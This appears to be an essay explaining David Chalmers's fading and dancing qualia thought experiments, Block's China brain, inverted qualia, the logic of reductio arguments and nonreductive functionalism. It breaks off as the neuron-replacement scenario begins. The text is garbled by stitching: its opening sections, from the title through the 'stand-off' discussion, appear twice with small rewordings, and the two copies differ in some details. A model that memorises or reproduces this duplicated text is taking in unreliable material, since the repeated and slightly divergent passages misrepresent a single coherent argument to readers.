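# Fading and dancing qualia: the reductio ad absurdum against absent and inverted qualia

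## Absent qualia, inverted qualia and the principle they challenge

Fading qualia and dancing qualia are two thought experiments that the philosopher David Chalmers presented in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and again a year later in his book *The Conscious Mind*. He used them to defend the view that the material of a brain does not matter to conscious experience. On this view, any system with the same organization as a conscious brain, in fine enough detail, has the same experiences as that brain, even if it is made of silicon chips. Two older hypotheses conflict with this view. The absent qualia hypothesis is that a silicon copy of a brain could behave just like the original but feel nothing. The inverted qualia hypothesis is that the copy could behave the same way but have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original sees red.

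"Qualia" (singular "quale") are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* treats this as the broad sense of the word, and in this sense it is hard to deny that there are qualia. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. Daniel Dennett reserves it for properties that are nonphysical, impossible to put into words and impossible for their owner to be wrong about, and then denies that anything has them. Ned Block (1995), in *Qualia*, complained that this is "what you get when you let an opponent of qualia define the term", and thought that a believer in qualia should allow for mistaken beliefs about them. Chalmers's arguments need only the broad sense. They depend on how badly a rational person could misjudge his own experience, and a definition that excluded all error would settle that question in advance.

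### Functional organization

The functional organization of a system is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, whatever the material of those parts. To specify one, Chalmers says, it is enough to give:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
- the dependency relations, meaning how the next state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the states of the components.

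A toy example shows how little this involves. Suppose a device has a button, a lamp and two components, A and B, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, the components change as follows.

| Button | A before the tick | A after the tick | B after the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | off | off | off |
| up | on | off | off |
| down | off | on | off |
| down | on | on | on |

The lamp shines whenever B is on, so it lights only if someone holds the button down for two ticks in a row. An electrician could build this with two relays, counting a closed relay as "on". A plumber could use two small tanks, counting a full tank as "on". Valves would fill the second tank only when the first is already full and the button is down, and a float in the second tank would work the lamp. Relays and tanks have almost nothing in common physically, but both devices realize the same functional organization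 because each divides into two parts whose states cause one another in the pattern of the table.

One system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. A third device might behave like the other two, lighting the lamp on the same occasions, but use a single three-state component that counts the ticks up to two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with two computers that both multiply numbers correctly but run quite different programs. So a claim that two systems "have the same organization" means little unless one specifies the level of detail. Chalmers notes that even a brain probably counts as a simple two-part system if one treats each hemisphere as a part. He wants a level fine enough to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, though a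 coarser level might also be, and he works with neurons throughout.

Chalmers also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question, because systems with the same pattern of organization can still differ. If two copies of the relay device start with A on in one and off in the other, pressing both buttons will light one lamp at the next tick and leave the other dark. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, whose brain might share his organization in a loose sense but who plainly does not share his experiences. Systems that share their organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states are *functional isomorphs* of each other.

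Chalmers uses that definition to state his principle of *organizational invariance*: any functional isomorph of a conscious system, such as a human being, has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original. The principle does not specify which organizations give rise to experience or explain why any of them do. It is also conditional, as Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. If the laws of nature turn out to permit no isomorph of a brain except another mass of neurons and glia, the principle would still hold, but there would be no silicon systems for it to apply to.

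### Absent qualia: the population of China and the water pipes

The absent qualia hypothesis is that a functional isomorph of a conscious being could lack experience entirely. Its supporters usually argue for it by describing a system that has the right organization but is so strange that it is hard to believe it feels anything.

The most famous such system is Block's. His target was functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as pain is a functional state, one defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The version he had in mind describes a mind by a "machine table". *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates such a table with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine has two states. In the first, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and puts the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces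 a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. The table leaves open what the two states consist of. A table for a human being would be of the same kind but far longer.

Block (1978) imagines a human-looking body whose head contains a crowd of little men instead of a brain. Lights in the head register signals from the sense organs, buttons drive the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man carries out one entry in a machine table: when the card shows his letter and his light goes on, he presses a certain button and changes the card. In a second version, China's billion citizens replace the little men. The government gives each citizen a two-way radio, satellites display the card where everyone can see it, and the population runs the body for an hour. If functionalism is true, the whole system has a mind and feels pain when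 somebody pinches the body. Block thought there was at least a prima facie doubt that there is anything it is like to be such a system. To the objection that it would run too slowly, he replied that we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only on time-lapse film, and that their slowness would be no reason to deny them minds.

But a billion people may be far too few. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who put the number of homunculi needed at no less than 10 to the power of 30 million. Machine tables easily lead to such numbers because they need entries for every state of the whole system, and n parts with two states each have 2ⁿ states between them. Other writers instead give each person the job of one neuron and treat the radio links as synapses. At Chalmers's figure of 10¹¹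 neurons, this version takes a hundred billion people, which is more than there are but still imaginable. It also fits his neuron-level definition of an isomorph most directly. The practical difficulties do not rule out the example. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* lists some of them (there are too few people, the system would be too slow, the citizens would get bored) but remarks that the story is still intelligible, so it is fair to ask whether the system would have mental states like ours.

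John Searle's 1980 example is a network of water pipes. A man opens and closes the valves according to a book of instructions, every connection stands for a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and correct answers in Chinese come out at the far end. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. His argument was about understanding, but Chalmers treats the pipes as a case of absent qualia because Searle's diagnosis extends naturally to experience. The diagnosis is that the pipes reproduce the form of the brain's activity but lack its causal powers. Searle did not claim that only neurons could have these powers, and he left it to empirical research whether some other chemistry would do. But functional organization in Chalmers's sense is a causal pattern, not just a formal one. The missing powers therefore count against organizational invariance only if they belong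 to the material itself, over and above the way its parts affect each other.

### Inverted qualia: the same organization with other colours

Inversion is the older idea. In the seventeenth century John Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the appearance that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow" and would sort flowers equally well, so nobody would ever discover the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor coined the term "inverted qualia" in 1972, when they used the idea to argue against functionalism. Others, including Sydney Shoemaker in 1982 and Terence Horgan in 1984, developed it. An isomorph with inverted qualia is still conscious, so many people find inversion easier to believe in than absent qualia, where the isomorph has no experience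 at all. If inversion is possible, organization may be enough to guarantee *some* experience without determining which experience it is.

Block tries to make inverted qualia plausible with a story in four stages. You begin with normal colour vision. Surgeons then put colour inverters behind your eyes, so red things look to you as green things used to. You adapt and automatically call tomatoes "red" again, although you remember that they once looked different. Finally, you lose those memories. You now function as you did at the first stage, in the respects that matter to Block, but your qualia are arguably reversed. Block considers the third stage the most open to objection, since the long relearning might have changed how tomatoes look to you.

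This story also differs from the case Chalmers's opponent needs. Inverters and relearned habits presumably change the wiring, so the person at the end is unlikely to be a neuron-for-neuron isomorph of the person at the beginning. To conflict with organizational invariance, the inverted qualia hypothesis requires two systems with the *same* fine-grained wiring but different colour experiences, and the difference must come from something other than organization, such as the physiology of the neurons.

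Human colour experience is also less symmetrical than Locke assumed. Yellow is most intense at a lighter shade than blue is, and people can distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green. An otherwise normal person whose colours were rotated in Locke's way would therefore be detectable, because he would judge the most intense of the colours he calls "blue" to be lighter than the most intense of those he calls "yellow". Shoemaker replied that the inversion need not involve our colours. A creature that saw only in black, white and grey could have its shades exchanged without any such clue, and Block added that there might be beings much like us whose colour experience was symmetrical enough. The asymmetries are a serious objection to the example of a neighbour who sees grass as red, but a weaker one to the general hypothesis, because an isomorph might have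 experiences of a kind quite foreign to us, which Chalmers also counts as a violation of his principle.

### Which kind of possibility

"Could" has at least three meanings in these debates, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. A situation is *logically* possible if its description involves no contradiction. It is *metaphysically* possible if things really could have been that way, given their natures. These two seem to differ. Reflection alone cannot tell us that gold has atomic number 79, so a story in which gold has some other number is coherent, but most philosophers hold that nothing with another number would be gold. *Nomological* possibility, which Chalmers also calls natural or empirical possibility, is narrower still and covers only what the actual laws of nature allow.

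Chalmers grants that absent and inverted qualia are intelligible, and that they may well be logically and even metaphysically possible. That possibility would refute the strongest forms of functionalism, because if pain is identical to a functional state, no possible world can contain the state without the pain. Organizational invariance is a weaker thesis. It concerns a lawful connection between organization and experience in the actual world, so a world with different laws is not a counterexample, just as the intelligibility of a world without relativity is not evidence against Einstein. Chalmers and his opponents here disagree only about whether absent and inverted qualia are nomologically possible.

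This makes the China case harder to use than it looks. Block argued that the arrangement is not obviously physically impossible, but that argument concerns only whether the system could exist. He relied on intuition for the further claim that it would lack experience under the laws that actually hold.

### A stand-off

Chalmers gave little weight to the intuition that a crowd with radios is unlikely to be conscious. A mass of 10¹¹ neurons also seems unlikely to produce consciousness, even though the brain does produce it.

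Block anticipated this reply in 1978. He argued that because we know we have both brains and qualia, we have overwhelming reason to disregard the oddness of brains, but no such reason to disregard the oddness of the little men. Nor can we infer that they feel pain from the screams of the body they control, because its designers built it to imitate our screams. I think Block is right that our evidence for qualia is weaker in the case of the little men. But his reply shows only that we lack a reason to ascribe experience to the population, not that we have a reason to deny that it has any. He acknowledged that his argument put the burden of proof on functionalists and that an independent argument for functionalism could undermine it.

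## Absent qualia, inverted qualia and the principle they challenge

The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments are thought experiments about whether the material of a brain matters to conscious experience. The philosopher David Chalmers used them in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), and again in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996), to argue that it does not. In his view, any system with the same organization as a conscious brain, in fine enough detail, has the same experiences as that brain, even if it is made of silicon chips. Two older hypotheses conflict with this view. A silicon copy of a brain might behave just like the original but feel nothing (the absent qualia hypothesis), or it might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original sees red (the inverted qualia hypothesis).

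"Qualia" (singular "quale") are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* calls this the broad sense of the word, in which it is hard to deny that there are qualia. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. Daniel Dennett, for instance, uses it only for properties that are nonphysical, impossible to put into words and impossible for their owner to be wrong about, and he denies that anything has them. Ned Block (1995), in *Qualia*, complained that this is "what you get when you let an opponent of qualia define the term", and thought that a believer in qualia should allow for mistaken beliefs about them. Chalmers's arguments need only the broad sense. They depend on how badly a rational person could misjudge his own experience, and a definition that excluded all error would settle that question in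 advance.

### Functional organization

The functional organization of a system is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, whatever the material of those parts. To specify one, according to Chalmers, it is enough to give:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
- the dependency relations, meaning how the next state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the states of the components.

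A toy example shows how little this involves. Suppose a device has a button, a lamp and two components, A and B, each of which is either on or off. At every tick of a clock, the components change as follows.

| Button | A before the tick | A after the tick | B after the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | off | off | off |
| up | on | off | off |
| down | off | on | off |
| down | on | on | on |

The lamp shines whenever B is on, so it lights only if someone holds the button down for two ticks in a row. An electrician could build this device with two relays, counting a closed relay as "on". A plumber could build it with two small tanks, counting a full tank as "on". Valves would fill the second tank only when the first is already full and the button is down, and a float in the second tank would work the lamp. Relays and tanks have almost nothing in common physically, but both devices realize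 the same functional organization because each has two parts whose states cause one another in the pattern of the table.

One system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. A third device might light the lamp on the same occasions using a single three-state component that counts the ticks up to two. It would behave like the other two devices, though its parts would not correspond to theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of two computers that both multiply numbers correctly but run quite different programs. So the claim that two systems "have the same organization" means little until one specifies the level of detail. Chalmers notes that even a brain probably counts as a simple two-part system if one treats each hemisphere as a part. He wants a level fine enough to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do.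 He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, though a coarser one might be too, and he mostly works with neurons.

Two systems can share a pattern of organization and still differ in behavior or experience, so Chalmers also requires that they be in corresponding states at the time in question. Suppose A is on in one copy of the relay device and off in another. Pressing both buttons lights one lamp at the next tick and leaves the other dark. Chalmers's own example is a sleeping twin, whose brain might share his organization in a loose sense but who plainly does not share his experiences. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they share a pattern of organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states.

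Chalmers uses this definition to state his principle of *organizational invariance*, which holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original. The principle starts from a system that is already conscious, such as a human being, and does not specify which organizations give rise to experience or why any of them do. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is also conditional. If the laws of nature turn out to permit no isomorph of a brain except another mass of neurons and glia, the principle would still hold, but it would not apply to any silicon system.

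### Absent qualia: the population of China and the water pipes

The absent qualia hypothesis is that a functional isomorph of a conscious being could have no experience. Its supporters usually argue for it by describing a system that has the same functional organization as a conscious being but is so strange that it is hard to believe it feels anything.

The most famous such system is Block's. His target was functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as pain is a functional state, one that a system is in by virtue of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The version he addressed describes a mind by a "machine table", which *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine has two states. In the first, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and puts the machine into the second state. In the second,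 a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. The table doesn't specify what the two states consist of. A table for a human being would be of the same kind but enormously longer.

Block (1978) imagines a human-looking body whose head contains a crowd of little men instead of a brain. Lights in the head register signals from the sense organs, buttons drive the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man follows one rule: when the card shows his letter and his light goes on, he presses a certain button and changes the card. In a second version, the China brain, the government of China gives each of its billion citizens a two-way radio, satellites display the card where everyone can see it, and the population runs the body for an hour. If functionalism is true, the whole system has a mind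 and can feel pain. Block thought there was at least a prima facie doubt that there is anything it is like to be such a system. To the objection that it would run too slowly, he replied that we might one day meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only on time-lapse film, and that their slowness would be no reason to deny them minds.

But a billion people may be far too few. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that it would take at least 10 to the power of 30 million homunculi. Machine tables can easily require numbers this large because they need entries for every state of the whole system, and n parts with two states each have 2ⁿ states between them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each person does the job of one neuron and radio links serve as synapses. This version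 fits Chalmers's neuron-level isomorphs most directly. At his figure of 10¹¹ neurons, it takes a hundred billion people, which is more than exist but still imaginable. The practical difficulties do not refute the example. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* lists several of them (too few people, too slow, the citizens would get bored) but adds that the story is still intelligible, so it is fair to ask whether the system would have mental states like ours.

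In 1980, John Searle described a man operating a network of water pipes. The man opens and closes valves according to written instructions, each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the system produces correct answers in Chinese. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so his subject was understanding rather than experience. Chalmers uses the pipes as a case of absent qualia, and Searle's diagnosis extends naturally to that case, since it holds that the pipes reproduce the form of the brain's activity but lack its causal powers. Searle did not claim that only neurons could have these powers, and he left it to empirical research whether some other chemistry would do. But Chalmers's functional organization is a causal pattern, so the missing powers count against organizational invariance only if they belong to the material itself and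 go beyond the way the parts affect each other.

### Inverted qualia: the same organization with other colours

Inversion is the older idea. In the seventeenth century, John Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the appearance that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow" and sort flowers equally well, and nobody would discover the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor coined the term "inverted qualia" in 1972, when they used the idea to argue against functionalism. Sydney Shoemaker in 1982 and Terence Horgan in 1984 were among those who took up the argument. If inversion is possible, organization may guarantee that a system has *some* experience without determining which one.

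Block offers a four-stage story to make it plausible that qualia could be inverted without a relevant change in function. You begin with normal colour vision. Surgeons then put colour inverters into your retinas, and red things look to you as green things used to. In time you adapt and call tomatoes "red" again without thinking, although you remember that they once looked different. Finally you lose those memories. You now function as you did at the first stage, in the respects that matter to Block, but your qualia are arguably inverted. Block considers the third stage the most open to objection, because adapting might itself have changed how tomatoes look.

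This story also differs from the case Chalmers's opponent needs. Inverters and relearned habits presumably change the wiring, so the person at the end is unlikely to be a neuron-for-neuron isomorph of the person at the beginning. The inverted qualia hypothesis conflicts with organizational invariance only if two systems can have the same fine-grained wiring but different colour experiences. The difference must then come from something other than organization, such as the physiology of the neurons.

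Human colour experience is also less symmetrical than Locke assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that yellow reaches its greatest intensity at a lighter shade than blue does, and that people can distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green. Someone with Locke's inversion, but otherwise normal, would therefore be detectable, because he would judge the most intense of the colours he calls "blue" to be lighter than the most intense of those he calls "yellow". Shoemaker answered that the inversion need not involve our full range of colours. For a creature that saw only in black, white and grey, light and dark could be swapped without any such clue. Block added that there might be beings much like us whose colour experience lacked these asymmetries. The asymmetries count strongly against the idea of a neighbour who sees grass as red, but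 less against the general hypothesis, because an isomorph's experiences might be of a kind quite foreign to us, and that would violate Chalmers's principle too.

### Which kind of possibility

"Could" has at least three meanings in these debates, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. A situation is *logically* possible if its description involves no contradiction. It is *metaphysically* possible if things really could have been that way, given their natures. These two kinds of possibility seem to differ. Reflection alone can't tell us that gold has atomic number 79, so a story in which gold has some other number is coherent, but on the common view nothing with another number would be gold. *Nomological* possibility, which Chalmers also calls natural or empirical possibility, is narrower still and covers only what the actual laws of nature allow.

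Chalmers accepts that absent and inverted qualia are intelligible, and that they may well be logically and perhaps even metaphysically possible. Their metaphysical possibility would refute the strongest forms of functionalism, because if pain is identical to a functional state, no possible world can contain the state without the pain. Organizational invariance is the weaker thesis that there is a lawful connection between organization and experience in the actual world. A world with different laws is not a counterexample to it, just as the intelligibility of a world without relativity is not evidence against Einstein. The dispute here is only about whether absent and inverted qualia are nomologically possible, meaning possible under the actual laws of nature.

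This makes the China case harder to use than it looks. Block argued that the system is not obviously physically impossible, but he relied mainly on intuition for the further claim that it would lack experience under the laws that actually hold.

### A stand-off

Chalmers gave little weight to the intuition that a crowd with radios would not be conscious, because a mass of 10¹¹ neurons also seems unlikely to give rise to consciousness, yet it does.

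Block anticipated this reply in 1978. He argued that we know we have brains and qualia, so we have overwhelming reason to disregard the oddness of brains, but no such reason in the case of the little men. He added that we cannot infer pain from the screams of the body they control, because its designers built it to imitate our screams. He was right that our evidence in the two cases is unequal, but this shows only that we lack a reason to ascribe experience to the population, not that we have a reason to deny it. Block claimed only that the burden of proof now lay with the functionalist, and he conceded that explaining why the absurdity was misleading would defeat his argument.

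Shoemaker had already tried to argue against absent qualia without relying on intuition. In 1975 he argued that a full functional duplicate of a person would share all the person's beliefs, including beliefs about being in pain, and that a being with such beliefs could not lack experience altogether. Block tried to rebut this, and Shoemaker replied in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. Anyone who thinks a system could believe it was in pain while feeling nothing will reject the second step. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out inverted qualia, which Shoemaker accepted were possible.

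Experiments offer little help, because an isomorph's answers depend on its organization. When asked what colour it sees, it will give the same answer as the original, whether it sees red, blue or nothing. Chalmers believed that a new argument could still break the deadlock, and he built a reductio on stories in which silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons. Pylyshyn had already discussed such a story in 1980, as had Savitt soon afterwards, Cuda in 1985 and Searle in 1992.

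## The form of the argument: assumption, absurd consequence, retraction

Chalmers framed both of his arguments as reductios ad absurdum. In a reductio, one assumes a claim, derives something unacceptable from it, and concludes that the claim is false. The strength of the argument depends on whether the consequence is a contradiction, a plain falsehood or just something very hard to believe.

### From contradiction to implausibility

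In the strict form, which mathematicians use, the consequence is a contradiction. Nicholas Rescher illustrates this with division by zero in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Reductio ad Absurdum*. Take a number x that is not 0, and assume that x ÷ 0 is some definite number Q. Then x = 0 × Q. But 0 times anything is 0, so x = 0, which contradicts the condition that x is not 0. Therefore, there is no such number Q.

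This proof uses more than the assumption. It also uses the rule that 0 times anything is 0 and the rule that division reverses multiplication. Write A for the assumption, K for the background facts and ⊢ for "one can derive". The general pattern is then:

If K and A together ⊢ a contradiction, then K ⊢ not-A.

Strictly, the contradiction shows only that A and K cannot all be true. We reject A because nobody doubts K.

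Rescher also recognizes two looser forms. In a reductio to a falsehood, the consequence is coherent but happens to be untrue. For example, if the lake had frozen last night, there would be ice at the shore this morning. We look and find none, so we conclude that the lake did not freeze.

In a reductio to an implausibility or anomaly, the consequence is merely hard to accept. Rescher gives a legal example. A man leaves a house, a bank account, a share in the family business and some costume jewellery. His will gives his sister any three of the valuables and his daughter the rest. The sister claims the house, a bracelet and a necklace. A judge would probably refuse, because her reading of the will would also let her take the house, the account and the business, leaving the daughter almost nothing. The man could have wanted that, but it is so unlikely that the judge would look for another reading.

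*What Makes The Reductio Ad Absurdum An Important Tool For Rationality?* (1998) points out that a conclusion reached in one of the looser ways is only as certain as the rejection of the consequence, and that in philosophy this rejection is usually an extra assumption from outside the thesis under attack. For example, we can understand the sister's reading of the will, but we also need to know something about fathers to find its consequence absurd.

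### The common skeleton

Chalmers's two odd cases are fading qualia and dancing qualia. In the first, chips gradually replace a person's neurons and his experience grows dim, but he still judges it to be vivid. In the second, a switch alternates between one of his brain circuits and a silicon duplicate, and his experience of an apple alternates between red and blue without his noticing. Both arguments have the following form, where H is the hypothesis Chalmers wants to refute and O is the odd case.

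1. H is nomologically possible. (Assumed for the reductio.)
2. If H is nomologically possible, then O is nomologically possible. (Derived by means of the thought experiment.)
3. O is not nomologically possible. (Accepted because O is so implausible.)
4. Therefore, H is not nomologically possible.

Lines 1 and 2 imply that O is possible, which contradicts line 3, so Chalmers retracts line 1. One could also leave out line 1 and argue directly from lines 2 and 3 by *modus tollens*: if P, then Q; not Q; therefore, not P. This inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject line 2 or line 3.

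Chalmers fills in the skeleton in three ways.

| Hypothesis (H) | Odd case (O) | Chalmers's verdict on the odd case in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| absent qualia | fading qualia | implausible |
| inverted qualia | dancing qualia | extremely implausible |
| absent qualia | dancing qualia | extremely implausible |

To derive line 2, Chalmers describes a series of systems between a conscious person and his isomorph and works out what must happen to experience along the way. This derivation is mostly deductive, but the claim "if absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible" also relies on a judgment of plausibility. In the series that leads to an isomorph without experience, experience might vanish all at once instead of fading. Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance as implausible rather than contradictory.

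Line 3 rests on general claims about rational subjects. Against fading qualia, Chalmers assumes that a rational, attentive conscious being is not massively wrong about its own present experience (here called the *accuracy premise*). Against dancing qualia, he assumes that a rational, attentive subject can notice a large change in its own experience (the *noticing premise*). He regards both as well-supported empirical claims, because in every familiar case conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately unless they are distracted or irrational.

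"Possible" also has to mean the same thing throughout. If it meant "logically possible", Chalmers would reject line 3, since he accepts that fading qualia may involve no contradiction. If it meant "possible with present technology", line 3 would be easy to accept, but line 4 would mean only that nobody can build the isomorph yet.

Because neither line 2 nor line 3 is certain, the doubts about them add up. If inverted qualia are possible, then either dancing qualia are possible too or the conditional linking them is false. The probability that inverted qualia are possible is therefore at most the probability that dancing qualia are possible plus the probability that the conditional is false. Suppose someone gives dancing qualia a 5 per cent chance of being possible and is 90 per cent sure of the conditional. They should then give inverted qualia at most a 15 per cent chance. These figures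 are made up, and Chalmers offers none. The inequality also doesn't determine whether someone who started out confident that inverted qualia are possible should lower that probability or raise the one for dancing qualia.

### How much Chalmers claims

Chalmers called this a plausibility argument rather than a conclusive proof. He thought conclusive proof was generally unavailable for consciousness, since nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that only one being is conscious. An opponent can still believe in absent or inverted qualia, but she has to accept the odd cases as well, and Chalmers thought this made her position harder to defend than she might have expected.

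He also granted that the odd cases are probably logically possible, though he found dancing qualia so extreme that they seemed "only just" possible. As an empirical hypothesis, he thought dancing qualia deserved no more attention than the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago. We have no reason to take that idea seriously, even though it is consistent and no observation could refute it, since our memories and the fossils would have come into existence with everything else.

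Chalmers compared his thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat in quantum mechanics. Schrödinger imagined a cat in a sealed box with a device that kills it if a radioactive atom decays. If one applies the quantum description of the atom to the whole box, the cat seems to end up in a combination of alive and dead until somebody looks. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics needs an account of what happens to the cat, and some accounts are easier to believe than others, although the example does not establish which interpretation is correct. Chalmers thought that every theory of consciousness likewise eventually needs an account of what happens to the person whose neurons are replaced.

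The comparison with Schrödinger's cat suggests a more modest conclusion than those Chalmers drew. Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics despite that thought experiment, whereas Chalmers thought his cases gave good reason to believe that organizational invariance is true. In 1995 he concluded from the fading case that absent qualia were very unlikely to be possible. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) concluded that they were "almost certainly impossible", although he had hardly altered the thought experiment. In both works he considered the dancing argument the more powerful, but Mogensen reports that by 2010 he had come to prefer the fading argument. The logic of the two arguments had not changed, so the verdicts depend a good deal on how strange the cases seem to the person judging them.

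Readers have also disagreed about why the odd cases are absurd. Some think the world would be bizarre if it contained large differences in experience that the subject could never detect. Others think the absurdity is that a sane and attentive person would be grossly mistaken about his own experience.

The choice affects which evidence counts against line 3. People sometimes fail to notice large changes in a scene, which psychologists call change blindness. Change blindness makes the odd cases look less absurd if the problem is gross error. It matters much less if the problem is that the subject could *never* detect the difference, because people can usually see a change they missed once someone points it out.

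Chalmers's wording mostly fits the view that the problem is gross error. He emphasizes that the person with faded qualia is rational and conscious but wrong about everything he is experiencing. But he also describes this person as "incapable of getting in touch" with his experience, which isn't true of people who make ordinary mistakes. So I think the objection from ordinary mistakes is relevant but incomplete. It shows that rational people can be wrong about their experience, but not that they could be wrong in a way that no amount of attention would correct.

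### A deduction with an inductive last step

The dancing argument looks more like a strict reductio in van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima's reconstruction, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (1998). One premise is a Coherence Principle, taken from Chalmers's book, which says that the laws connecting physical states with experience keep consciousness and cognition in step. Someone with the visual experience of a basketball game, for example, is disposed to think and act as though he is at one. They then assume that organizational invariance is false and derive a person whose colours dance while he reports no change. This contradicts the Coherence Principle, so the assumption must be rejected.

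Van Heuveln and colleagues explain that inverted qualia do not by themselves violate the Coherence Principle. Two different experiences can both fit the same thoughts, as with the two men in Locke's example, so each man's consciousness matches his cognition. Chalmers therefore needs the thought experiment, in which the switch turns a difference between two systems into a change that one person does not notice. That unnoticed change violates the principle.

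The contradiction in this version is a conflict with the Coherence Principle, which has exceptions. Van Heuveln and colleagues mention blindsight, in which people with brain damage can respond to visual information that they seem not to experience. They therefore call the result of the deduction "untenable" rather than impossible. They describe the derivation of the odd case as deductive and its rejection as inductive. The derivation supports line 2 of the skeleton above, and the rejection supports line 3.

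They accept the inductive step but object that Chalmers never validly derives the odd case, because he has not shown that any single subject *experiences* the change from red to blue. A critic who thinks rational people could fail to notice such a change can instead accept the derivation and reject line 3.

Their reconstruction also includes background assumptions that the argument does not need, namely that materialism is false and that experience depends on physical states only through laws of nature. Chalmers holds both views, but he says that his discussion of inverted qualia does not depend on whether materialism or dualism is true. A materialist can accept lines 2 and 3 and draw the same conclusion.

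### Why the conclusion is limited to the laws of nature

Even if the arguments succeed, they rule out absent and inverted qualia only under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers gives two reasons why they cannot show that such cases are logically or metaphysically impossible.

Fading and dancing qualia are intelligible, however implausible they may be. Some philosophers might reply that the concept of qualia implies that the person who has them can notice differences between them, which would make undetectable dancing a contradiction. Chalmers considers this claim controversial.

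His other reason applies even if that reply is correct. Both arguments start from the empirical fact that some system, such as Chalmers himself, has experiences of a certain kind. Call its functional organization F and its experiences E. If fading and dancing qualia were logically impossible, one might be able to prove this:

Necessarily, *if* one system with organization F has experiences E, then every system with organization F has experiences E.

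But the stronger forms of functionalism require this:

Necessarily, every system with organization F has experiences E.

The impossibility of fading and dancing qualia would not rule out a world with different laws of nature in which people and silicon isomorphs have organization F but feel nothing. Nobody's qualia would fade or dance there, because nobody would have any. The conditional statement is true of this world because no system in it has E, but the unconditional statement is false.

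To rule it out, one would have to show that F could not exist without experience. Chalmers thinks the most tenable way to do this may be through analytic functionalism, the view that claims about mental states are, by their meaning, claims about functional roles. But using that view to complete the argument would assume the kind of functionalism the argument is meant to prove.

### Nonreductive functionalism

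Chalmers calls the resulting view *nonreductive functionalism*. On this view, the right functional organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, but experience need not be reducible to that organization.

It is easy to confuse the question of which physical properties experience depends on with the question of how strong that dependence is. Chalmers's answer to the first is functional organization. For a nonreductive functionalist, the dependence need not hold in every possible world and may be more like the law of gravity. Masses always attract each other in our world, but they might not in another possible world.

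The view is therefore compatible with some forms of physicalism, and also with property dualism, which holds that physical systems such as brains have experiential properties in addition to their physical ones. Chalmers, who argues for a form of dualism elsewhere in his book, can consistently hold that any system organized like a brain will have experience.

Nonreductive functionalism implies that, in the actual world, Searle's water pipes and Block's population of China would have the same experiences as a brain if they shared its fine-grained organization. Biochemistry would affect experience only through its effect on functional organization. A drug could dull pain by changing how neurons affect one another, but replacing the neurons with parts that affect one another in exactly the same way would leave the pain unchanged.

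## The fading qualia argument step by step

The fading qualia argument begins with two functional isomorphs. One is a conscious person, whom Mogensen calls Dave. The other, Robot, has a silicon chip wherever Dave has a neuron, and its chips affect one another exactly as Dave's neurons do. For the reductio, Chalmers assumes that Robot feels nothing because silicon is the wrong material. He could have chosen any other difference between the two except one in organization.

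### From Dave to Robot, one neuron at a time

Imagine a copy of Dave in which a chip has replaced one neuron. The neighbouring neurons still send electrical and chemical signals, so the chip needs a converter that turns these into digital signals. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and a second converter turns the result back into electrical and chemical signals. As long as the chip responds to every input as the neuron would have, the rest of the brain carries on as before and the functional organization stays the same.

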